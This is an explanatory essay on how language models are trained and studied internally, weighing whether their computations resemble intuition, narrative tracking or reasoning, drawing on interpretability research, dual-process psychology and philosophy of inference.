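# Intuition-like and reasoning-like processes inside language models trained to predict the next token

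## How a language model is trained and how its internals are studied

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers first train it on this task using an enormous body of writing, then train it further to act as an assistant. The resulting systems answer questions, write verse and solve hard problems, but it is often unclear how. A right answer may come straight from an association that the training text made strong, much as a person recognises a face without reasoning about it. It may also depend on an intermediate conclusion that the network forms and then uses, or on a running record of where the characters in a story are and what each one knows. The output can look the same in each case, so researchers have built tools for examining the computation itself. Their findings are about how models function,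 which is a separate question from whether models have experiences.

### Training on the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens roughly match words, but words in other languages break into more pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12 words of a German title by Einstein. Given some context, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's example, the network sees "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

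During training the right answer is already there, since it is simply the next token of the text. The training program turns the network's prediction into a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log p(true next token)

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39 nats, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Each doubling of the probability lowers the loss by the same 0.69 nats, whether it goes from 0.25 to 0.5 or from 0.001 to 0.002. The training program averages the loss over many tokens, then adjusts every weight in the network slightly to lower that average. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text.

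During training, the network predicts each token from the true text before it, even where its own earlier predictions were wrong. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing. The network therefore learns only by continuing other people's text. The loss depends on the probability the network gives the true token, regardless of how it was produced, so a memorised answer and an inferred one score the same if that probability is the same.

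### One forward pass

Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that stacks many similar layers. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. The network first looks up each token of the context in the embedding, a table that holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. It also incorporates information about each token's position.

Each position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, much later layers can still read a result from an early one. Jurafsky and Martin put the number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

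Attention moves information between positions. Take the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The vector for "it" starts out as a generic pronoun, and to be any use for prediction it needs something from "chicken" and "road". An attention head (one of several working side by side in each layer) computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

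weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (query_i · key_j / √d), for j ≤ i

output_i = Σ weight(i, j) × value_j

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The restriction to j ≤ i blocks attention to later tokens, so the network can't copy the token it is supposed to predict. A final matrix resizes the heads' combined output, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

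The MLP processes the vector at each position separately, so any information it uses about earlier words must have come through attention. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. It uses the same weights at every position but different weights in each layer.

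After the final layer, the network multiplies the last position's vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the vocabulary had only four words, with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, softmax would give the probabilities in the example above, 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The stream mostly represents the current token in the lower layers and usually represents the next token towards the top.

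Each pass through the network produces probabilities for the next token, and a separate step picks one. The software may take the most probable token or, more commonly, draw one at random according to the probabilities, often after slightly raising those of the likeliest tokens. It then adds the token to the context and runs the network again. If asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model might produce "Charles" in one pass and then, with "Charles" included in its input, "Darwin" in the next.

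Earlier text and computation can affect a language model's next prediction in two ways. The written text is fed back into the network at the first layer, so every layer can process it. Through attention, the model also directly reads the vectors computed at earlier positions. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to its own position and does not change as the text grows, so a result computed there stays available even if it was never written out.

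### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. It continues whatever text it is given, which often doesn't help the user. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a user asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model answered "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", which is a plausible next line if the text is a list of exercises.

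Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers continue training the model on instructions paired with good responses. This stage keeps the next-token loss and changes only the text. Preference training comes next and changes the objective. People or other models compare two responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, pretraining builds knowledge, fluency and broad capabilities, while reinforcement learning improves performance on verifiable questions and can lead to more complex behaviour.

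The best-known case studies of a model's internals used a post-trained model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model, released in October 2024. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, also covers experiments on GPT-2, a base model, and on small transformers trained from scratch on symbolic puzzles. Finding a mechanism in Haiku shows that it exists in the finished assistant, but not whether it came from next-token prediction alone or from a later stage of training. Fine-tuning can build new internal concepts. For example, Lindsey and colleagues describe a "harmful request" feature that fine-tuning seems to have assembled from concepts learned in pretraining.

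### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal vectors without changing the network. To test whether a model keeps track of where a character is, for example, the researcher records the residual stream at some layer for several thousand short stories, labels each story "kitchen" or "garden", and fits a simple rule that predicts the label from the vector. If the rule also works on new stories, the vector carries the information. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes linear probing only as a way to analyse whether the stream encodes something. The glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that the evidence is correlational. The vector may contain the information without any later layer using it. A flexible probe can also learn the task by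 itself, so careful researchers train the same probe on arbitrary labels and check that it does much worse.

The logit lens needs no training at all. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the network's own final step to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as the ordinary output formula with an earlier vector put in:

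reading at layer ℓ = softmax(LN(h_ℓ) × W_U)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, LN is a rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The reading is a ranked list of tokens, and it can include things the output conceals. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which lens readings contained facts that the model was under explicit instruction not to reveal.

The unembedding matrix suits the vectors of the last layer, so the lens can print nonsense if an earlier layer holds the same content in a different arrangement. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer and gives better-calibrated readings. The newer Jacobian lens, according to *MicroLens* (2026), uses the average effect that a change at a given layer has at the top of the network. All these lenses give their readings as single tokens, so they work poorly for anything that lacks a one-token name. A lens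 can also get a good ranking score just by predicting commas, spaces and other common tokens, according to a LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*.

In an intervention, the researcher deliberately changes some internal activity and observes what happens to the output. Activation patching runs two prompts that differ in a single respect, copies a vector from the first run into the same place in the second, and checks whether the second answer changes to match the first. Steering adds a chosen direction to the stream. Inhibition reduces a feature's activity, and Lindsey and colleagues push it past zero, to a negative multiple of its normal value. If the output changes as predicted, that is good evidence that the activity contributed to the output, which a probe cannot establish.

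Even so, a strong intervention may put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces. An intervention can also understate a mechanism's importance, because removing one mechanism may change very little if others support the same answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore regards strict necessity as too narrow a test of whether a mechanism matters. The researchers typically tried an intervention at a range of layers and used the layer with the largest effect, so the reported effects are closer to a best case than to an average.

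An attribution graph traces a route all the way from prompt to output. Individual neurons are poor units for this because most respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the language model's MLP layers, using a very large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. The training penalises both inaccurate imitation and too much feature activity. Their largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active per token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Replacing the original MLPs with these features produces a "replacement model".

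For each prompt, the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The direct influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. Each influence is drawn as an arrow in a graph, and a feature's total input is the sum of the values on the arrows pointing at it. The full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

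In one example, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the name of a made-up organisation, and has to finish the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and the paths meet at features that promote "DAG".

The reliability of such a picture depends on the replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. On moderately hard test prompts, which the original got right with less than 80% confidence, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model agreed with the original's top token half the time. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%. Error nodes make the totals exact on the prompt under study, but nobody can interpret them. In one garbled request for malware, they made up almost everything on the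 garbled words.

Because the graph treats attention as fixed, it also doesn't explain why attention went to a particular word. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention went there because that word came just after "Aunt". The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model. Across pairs of features, influence in the graph agreed fairly well with the measured effect of switching a feature off (rank correlation 0.72), though predictions become much worse many layers downstream of a change.

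Other groups can build graphs with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), a public software library whose developers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Most of the well-known examples still come from Anthropic, and their selection calls for as much caution as the method. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes, call them "undoubtedly a biased sample", and reasonably offer them as existence proofs. A well-tested graph is good evidence that a mechanism operated on a particular prompt, but it doesn't show how common that mechanism is in the other three quarters of prompts or in ordinary use.

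## What would count as intuition, narrative or reasoning inside a network

Researchers can uncover a mechanism with an attribution graph or an intervention, but they still have to decide whether to call it reasoning, intuition or something else. These words come from descriptions of people, and psychologists have argued for decades about where intuition ends and reasoning begins. Their arguments rule out several tempting ways to test for either in a network.

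### Intuition as recognition

In everyday speech, an intuition is a quick answer whose source the person can't describe. Herbert Simon's *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992) gives the example of an expert cook who is asked how long a dish should stay in the oven. The cook answers promptly and attributes the answer to experience. On Simon's account, the situation supplies a cue, the cue gives access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." People recognise a friend's face in the same way, without being able to list the features they recognised it by.

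Simon modelled this with "productions", rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". One rule might take a doctor from a set of symptoms to a diagnosis, which can then trigger a second rule that retrieves the treatment. Each step is recognition, but the treatment depends on an intermediate conclusion, so the two steps together look like a small piece of reasoning.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both accepted Simon's definition of intuition, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting intuition's errors and Klein its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agree that skilled intuition needs both an environment with valid cues and enough practice to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. By contrast, experts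 making long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because large historical events are too complex to forecast.

An intuitive answer may come to mind even without skill, and feel just as convincing. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the undergraduates at top American universities give the wrong answer, and about 90% do at some less selective ones. An intuition can be right or wrong, so a network's accuracy doesn't show whether it used one.

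### The contrast with deliberation

Dual-process theories divide thinking into an intuitive kind, Type 1, and a reflective kind, Type 2. Popular accounts add many other contrasts, such as fast and slow, parallel and serial, unconscious and conscious, and associative and rule-based. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends the division but treats most of these contrasts as correlates rather than defining features. In its account, Type 1 processes are autonomous and don't require working memory, the limited store that holds information while people use it. Type 2 processes require working memory and involve "cognitive decoupling", or keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one, as when someone asks "what if?".

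They call it a fallacy to treat every fast process as Type 1, since a person can quickly and carelessly apply a rule using working memory. Rule-following doesn't separate Type 1 from Type 2 either, because any automatic process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense.

Their evidence includes experiments on arguments in which logic and common sense conflict. People accepted an invalid argument 71% of the time when its conclusion was believable (some addictive things are not cigarettes) and 10% of the time when it was unbelievable (some millionaires are not rich people). Time pressure, or a second task that filled working memory, lowered logical accuracy and increased the influence of belief. If these constraints had just made people guess, the influence of belief would have decreased too.

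In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) disputes a common assumption in theories of fast and slow thinking, that people cannot reach some answers by intuition. In "two-response" experiments, people first answer under time pressure, often while memorising something, and then answer again with as much time as they like. People who answer problems like the bat and ball correctly the second time have often given the same answer the first time. In one large study, limiting deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%. De Neys concedes that nobody can prove such participants didn't deliberate at all, because the theory sets no threshold, in seconds or mental load, between intuition and deliberation.

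The dispute continues. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, reply that research on how people work out what others believe contains abundant evidence that some answers are tied to one kind of process. *Only One?* (2013) objects that the model Evans and Stanovich end up with looks much like the single-process account they oppose. De Neys argued in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* (2021) that the evidence cannot settle whether there are two processes or one, and that settling it would not explain the mechanisms.

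Researchers can examine and alter a network's mechanism directly, so they can study it without first settling how intuition and reasoning differ in people. The useful part of the human contrast is that reasoning keeps an intermediate result and uses it in later steps. A separate question is whether a network also has anything like the small shared store that global workspace theory proposes for the mind.

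### Tests for a network

Suppose someone asks a model in which city the author of *Dracula* was born. The model may have a direct association between the title and Dublin. It may also first identify Bram Stoker and then retrieve Stoker's birthplace. Four findings together would be good evidence of this second, reasoning-like route:

1. **Presence.** A representation of Stoker appears in the internal activity, although the question doesn't name him.
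2. **Order.** It forms before the answer, at an earlier layer or an earlier token position.
3. **Replacement.** When a researcher replaces it with a representation of Mary Shelley, the answer changes to London, where Shelley was born.
4. **New combinations.** The same process works for books and birthplaces that never appeared together in training.

Finding a representation of Stoker before the answer appears doesn't show that the network used it, because the title might activate it as a by-product while the answer comes straight from the title's association with Dublin. Replacing it with a representation of Mary Shelley can settle this, but only if the answer changes to her birthplace, since almost any large disturbance can make a network give a wrong answer. It also helps to ask for the author's birth year. If the representation really works as "the author", the same replacement should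 change that answer from 1847 to 1797.

Psychologists can sometimes do something roughly equivalent with people. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss why people who go through humiliating initiations come to like the group more. On one explanation, they believe that they aren't stupid and that only a stupid person would suffer for a poor group, so they conclude that the group is good. The effect disappears in people who think they are stupid, as it should if a premise were missing.

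It is hard to guarantee that a combination is new to a model trained on trillions of tokens, because nobody can easily check all of its training data. Researchers have much better control when they train small models on artificial facts, but these models are less like the ones people use.

The tests also need to limit what counts as an intermediate conclusion, since every layer of a network produces intermediate activity. They could reasonably require the activity to represent a claim that is true or false on its own, such as "the author is Stoker", and to be usable by more than one later step.

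An intuition-like process has no such intermediate conclusion. It goes from cues to answer directly, or along several routes that each add some support, as in the made-up acronym "NDAG", where three words of the name separately promoted their letters. Failing to find an intermediate conclusion is weak evidence of an intuition-like process, because the network may represent one in a form the probe cannot read. The evidence is stronger if researchers trace the direct routes and show that disrupting them changes the answer, while disrupting the most likely intermediates does not. Both kinds of process may also contribute to the same answer, in varying proportions.

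### Stories followed and stories told

"Narrative" could mean a story that a model follows or one that it generates about itself, and these need different tests. Suppose Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben then moves them to a shelf. A reader who follows the story knows where the keys are and where Anna will look for them. If a network keeps a comparable record, researchers should be able to find it, see it change at the right sentence, and alter the continuation by editing it. Editing only the record of Anna's belief should produce a continuation in which she looks on the shelf, without changing where the keys are. Updating the record may be reasoning-like, since the model has to infer from "Anna was away" that "Anna still thinks they are in the drawer".

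People also tell stories about why they did things, and these are often wrong. Kahneman and Klein describe experiments in which people judge whether the average German car costs more or less than a given figure, and then estimate the average price. People give much higher estimates when the figure is $100,000 than when it is $30,000, but confidently deny that the figure influenced them. A model's account of how it reached an answer could also be wrong, so researchers need to compare it with the mechanism that their interventions reveal. A false account doesn't show that the model failed to reason, because the model may have used an intermediate conclusion and then described a different method.

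### Four hard cases

**A lookup table** stores an answer next to each question. It contains no intermediate conclusion to replace, and it can't answer a question that isn't in the table. It is therefore an extreme case of an intuition-like process, much cruder than human recognition, which still works when a friend gets a new haircut. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider a slightly different system, which has a built-in routine for going from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". They deny that this is inference, because the rule is specific to rain. Someone who can reason from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q" can do so whatever p and q are about.

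A language model is harder to dismiss as a lookup table. *Language and Thought* (2025) points out that even a model that only repeated its training text would have to choose which text to repeat, and calls that choice an extraordinarily difficult inference problem. This is a fair point about open-ended conversation, where questions seldom recur word for word. Researchers should therefore also look for intermediate conclusions in how a model chooses what to repeat.

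A pocket calculator passes all four tests. To add 27 and 38 column by column, it adds 7 and 8, keeps the 5 and carries a 1. It computes the carry before the answer, and changing the carry to 0 changes the answer from 65 to 55. The method also works for numbers nobody has added before, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers with up to eight digits would need 10 quadrillion entries.

A calculator has a reasoning-like process, but only for arithmetic, and few people would say that it reasons. Gilestro argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that a criterion for intelligence should be measurable, apply equally to humans and animals, and stay fixed once the evidence arrives, which is a good reason not to add a fifth test just to exclude calculators. *Language and Thought* sets a standard of range, which a system can fail even if it does well on structure. To meet it, a system must make reasonably good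 inferences about many subjects, such as language, causation and mathematics, by something more than memorisation.

A chess player's instant move is Simon's standard example of intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that masters can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. A master who plays many weaker opponents at once hardly looks ahead, yet according to Simon plays only a little worse than in a tournament. If the position leads straight to the move, the process is intuition-like. But if the master notices an undefended piece and chooses the move because of it, the process includes an intermediate conclusion, even if it takes less than a second.

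**A memorised proof** is the reverse case, since someone can recite every step without reasoning. Each line may even depend on the one before, because a person who forgets one line often forgets the rest. Changing a number halfway through tests whether the person is reasoning. Someone who is using the steps will carry the change through to the end, while someone who is reciting will probably continue with the original lines or get stuck.

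### Speed and writing

The last two cases show why the distinction between intuition and reasoning differs from the distinctions between fast and slow and between written and unwritten. Speed is an especially poor guide in a standard transformer because every forward pass runs through the same layers, so a recalled name and an inferred one can take the same time to produce.

Writing gives a model another place to keep intermediate results. Simon describes a similar choice in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. Some people plan the moves in their heads, while others move a disk, look at the new arrangement and work out the next move from that. Both groups solve the puzzle step by step, but they keep track of their progress in different places. A chain of thought can likewise record steps that the answer depends on, while latent reasoning leaves no text.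 But a chain of thought can also be a recitation, or an explanation of an answer that the model reached some other way.

### Whether reasoning requires "taking"

Many philosophers would say that the four tests leave out the most important part of reasoning. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) imagines waking up and remembering that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. On his view, this is an inference only if he takes the first two beliefs to support the conclusion and draws it for that reason, so it is not enough that those beliefs cause it. Philosophers call this requirement the taking condition.

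The condition is meant to separate inference from association. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), Boghossian imagines a gloomy person who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think of the suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he doesn't regard the fun as evidence of suffering. The condition also fits the way people blame each other for jumping to conclusions but not for bad digestion. Boghossian argues that machines don't infer in this sense because people don't hold them responsible for their reasoning.

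The classic objection, which goes back to an 1895 paper by Lewis Carroll, is a regress. Suppose "these premises support the conclusion" becomes a third premise. The thinker must then take all three to support the conclusion, which calls for a fourth premise, and so on without end. A similar problem arises if people have to infer that the premises support the conclusion, because they would also have to take the premises of that inference to support its conclusion.

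Boghossian (2018) answers that in basic cases people simply have a vivid impression that the conclusion follows. This impression can then guide their thinking without further inference, much as a tennis player's intention to use a backhand for balls on the left guides each stroke. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) had already objected to views of this kind that it is unclear how an impression leads anyone to the conclusion unless it acts as another premise or sets off further reasoning. They also doubt that children and animals have the concept of support, although both seem able to reason. They find it plausible that a reasoner must treat the premises as supporting the conclusion, but this doesn't require a separate thought that the premises support it. Wright (2012) and *Inference Without the Taking Condition* would also drop the taking condition.

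Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum keep a thin version of taking, in which the rule is built into how the mind works. They cite an experiment in which people saw "if p, then q" for 2.5 seconds and then "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. This made "q" easier to process. Showing "q" in the same way did not make "p" easier to process, so the effect followed the logic and was more than an association between the two. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), which brings this debate to language models, notes that a built-in rule covers much of what taking is meant to describe.

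For a functional question, the regress is a reason not to require a separate representation of "these premises support this conclusion". Any system must at some point move from premises to conclusion without consulting another statement, and a network's weights can do this. Boghossian's gloomy person is still a useful warning against mistaking association for inference. Testing new combinations partly addresses this, because an association between two particular thoughts doesn't extend to new ones. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest also checking whether new information changes the inference. A person who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that they are yellow, whereas explanation alone won't break a conditioned association. Similarly, a model that reads "in this story, Mary Shelley wrote *Dracula*" should give London, where Shelley was born, as the author's birthplace.

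Passing these tests would not make a model a responsible thinker in Boghossian's sense, though he allows that transitions based on content may explain what people call inference in machines. Other sceptics start from statistics. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes a model's inference as purely statistical, with "fire" often following "smoke" because the words occur together in its training text. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) treats a model as a Markov kernel, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token given the context, and concludes that its reasoning is not meaningfully separate from inference under uncertainty. These descriptions may be right about the output without settling which mechanism produces it. Two networks could give identical probabilities for every question about where the authors in a fixed list of books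 were born, even if one identifies the author first and the other stores each birthplace with the title. Replacing Stoker with Shelley inside the network would change the answer only in the first.

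## What training on the next token rewards

Two networks that give identical probabilities have the same training loss, however they compute those probabilities. Yet some people argue from the training objective that a system trained only to predict tokens cannot be reasoning, and others that a good enough predictor must be.

### The parrot argument

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". On their account, a model stitches together forms of words from its training text according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Critics often support this picture with an argument that has three premises:

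1. Training rewards a model only for giving the true next token a high probability.
2. A model can do that with statistics about which words occur together, without representing what the text is about.
3. Training gives a model nothing more than its objective requires.

They conclude that a language model only reproduces surface statistics.

Base models are trained only to predict the next token. The assistants people use also go through post-training, although Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) note in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that next-token prediction still uses the vast majority of the data and computation.

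The amount of training text limits how well a model can predict from word statistics alone. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, while Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. Real text uses only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, but most long passages are still new to the model, so a table of past continuations would seldom help. The model has to generalise from passages that are similar in some way, whether they share a phrase or, at a deeper level, a line of argument. Limited data therefore rules out pure lookup, but it doesn't establish how deep the similarities a model uses are.

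A simple objective can produce a complicated system, so the weakest premise is that training gives a model nothing more than its objective requires. Hussain and colleagues point out that by the same logic humans are "just next-child producers", since evolution selected for reproduction. The blogger Scott Alexander developed the comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Evolution shaped the brain's learning algorithms, and on one influential theory those algorithms work largely by predicting the next sensation. Yet someone doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, not about reproduction or the next sensation. Alexander's example from a language model is predicting line breaks, which is next-token prediction in the most literal sense. Claude does this with a method that nobody could have inferred from the objective. Anthropic researchers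 found that it tracks its place in the line using helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare the current length with the expected one.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, wrote that a bare model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. He explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that he was concerned with when it is appropriate to use words like "belief", and he rejected the reductionist reading of his article, though readers have often taken him for a supporter of the parrot argument. People normally use "belief" of creatures that can find things out, for instance by walking over to a pot to see whether it is full of water, which a simple chatbot can't do. The 2022 article was more open to describing models as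 reasoning, because logic works the same way whatever the premises are about, so a model's lack of contact with the world doesn't count against its reasoning. But Shanahan thought that people could fully trust a model's arguments only if they reverse-engineered it and found a mechanism faithful to logic.

### The detective argument

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known argument on the other side in a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page the detective gathers everyone together and announces that the criminal's name is... The next word is the name, and Sutskever argued that a model which gets better at predicting such words must understand the text better. He made the general claim to the podcaster Dwarkesh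 Patel in the same month, arguing that a good enough predictor must grasp the reality that produced the text. His argument also has three premises:

1. Some tokens depend on reasoning, or on facts that the text doesn't state.
2. Predicting those tokens well requires working out what they depend on.
3. Training produces models that predict them well.

It follows that training produces models that reason, at least about some things.

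Some tokens clearly depend on reasoning, but a model may have other ways to predict them. If the next token names the murderer in a detective novel, the model may have read reviews that give the name away, or learned that the culprit in such novels is rarely the first suspect. Such shortcuts can be useful in training even though their predictions are imperfect.

The reward for solving the case is also very small. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, on the murderer's name. A model that has solved the case can avoid almost all of that loss, but only on one token. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, this lowers the average loss by about 0.00002 nats. Later mentions of the murderer are much easier to predict because the name is already in the text. A model can therefore have a low average loss while doing badly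 on the tokens that need reasoning. The incentive is larger for methods that help with many texts, such as general methods for arithmetic or for keeping track of people.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example meant to rule out shortcuts. A physics professor thinks silently about a student's question and then gives a novel answer. According to the page, a model that could predict this answer the first time it appeared would need to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This is a reasonable inference, since a model can't recall an answer that doesn't exist yet. But it applies only to a model that can predict such answers, and the training objective alone doesn't show that any model can.

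Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) takes the argument furthest, claiming that predicting text can demand more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factorise each product to predict what comes next. The model also has to work out which mistakes people will make, though people make them without trying. Writers may also spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict in a fixed number of layers per token. Yudkowsky concludes that the objective still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level.

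The primes example also shows the limits of the argument. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT won't factorise large numbers; the objective would reward a model for doing so, but training doesn't produce one that can. In the discussion below the essay, one critic objected that we can learn little from the lowest possible loss about what a particular system can reach. A defender replied that Yudkowsky needed only the weaker claim that the objective still favours improvements beyond human ability. Both points seem right. Sutskever himself later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", which makes it harder to infer real understanding directly from better prediction.

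Neither argument establishes what is inside a model. The parrot argument assumes that a simple objective produces a simple mechanism, and the detective argument assumes that a model reasons because training rewards reasoning. But what a model learns also depends on the network's design, the data and the path that learning takes.

### How later tokens shape earlier computation

Training on the next token can encourage the network to compute information several tokens before it is useful. If a text begins "Multiply 17 by 6 and add 5", computing the product, 102, at "6" doesn't help to predict the next word, "and", but it may help several tokens later, when the answer comes. Later positions read the vectors at earlier positions through attention, so training to reduce the error on a later token also adjusts the computation that produced those vectors.

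The gradient is the set of corrections that would lower the loss. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write it as a sum over pairs of positions:

gradient = Σ over i, Σ over j ≥ i, of the effect on the loss at j of the weights as used at i

When j equals i, the term concerns the next token. When j is greater than i, it rewards work at position i that helps with a later prediction. Wu and colleagues call such work pre-caching if it is irrelevant to predicting the next token. They contrast it with "breadcrumbs", information that the network computes because it helps now and that also happens to help later.

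To separate breadcrumbs from pre-caching, they trained "myopic" models. Attention in these models can still read earlier vectors, but the training program blocks the correction that would normally flow back through it. A myopic model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but training doesn't reward it for pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that makes pre-caching worthwhile. At each position the network receives a random number, which it usually has to repeat. Occasionally it must multiply each of the previous ten numbers by ten and add up the sines of the results. Computing all ten sines at once is difficult for a two-layer network, but it can compute one at each position and add them when needed. The network learned this solution under ordinary training. Even when the sum was needed at only 1% of positions, so that about nine sines in ten were never used, the ordinary model had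 a scaled error of 0.096. The myopic model had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

Pre-caching mattered much less in ordinary language. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design reached a loss of 3.28 nats with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave the true token about 11% less probability on a geometric average. A model that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of reading them came from breadcrumbs. In experiments with the Pythia models, which go up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. But these runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap could come from undoing what that training had built.

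Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another route. For any layer and position, they divide the gradient exactly into three parts:

- **Direct learning** comes from the loss on the immediate next token, through the vector at that position.
- **Pre-caching** comes from the loss on later tokens, through attention to that vector.
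- **Circuit sharing** comes from every path that bypasses that vector. It can still change the vector because the network uses the same weights at all positions.

Circuit sharing means that a network can apply a skill even at positions where it isn't useful. If a network learns to identify the subject of a sentence because this helps it choose between "is" and "are", the same weights may identify the subject at many other positions. Finding information that doesn't help predict the next token is therefore weak evidence that the network computed it to help predict later tokens.

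Rofin and colleagues tested this with small puzzles. In one, the network reads random tokens and must then produce those that most often followed the letter A. This takes two attention steps, one to mark the tokens that come after A and another to collect them. Marking doesn't immediately help the network while it is still reading, so myopic models were not rewarded for it and could not learn to solve the puzzle.

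They then trained tiny models on simple children's stories, where myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well in both models, but pre-caching seemed to matter more for a feature that recorded how far into the story a passage came. The gap in loss is several times the one in Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, even though the models were smaller, so size is not the only factor. Wu and colleagues stress that the amount of pre-caching depends on the design and the data together.

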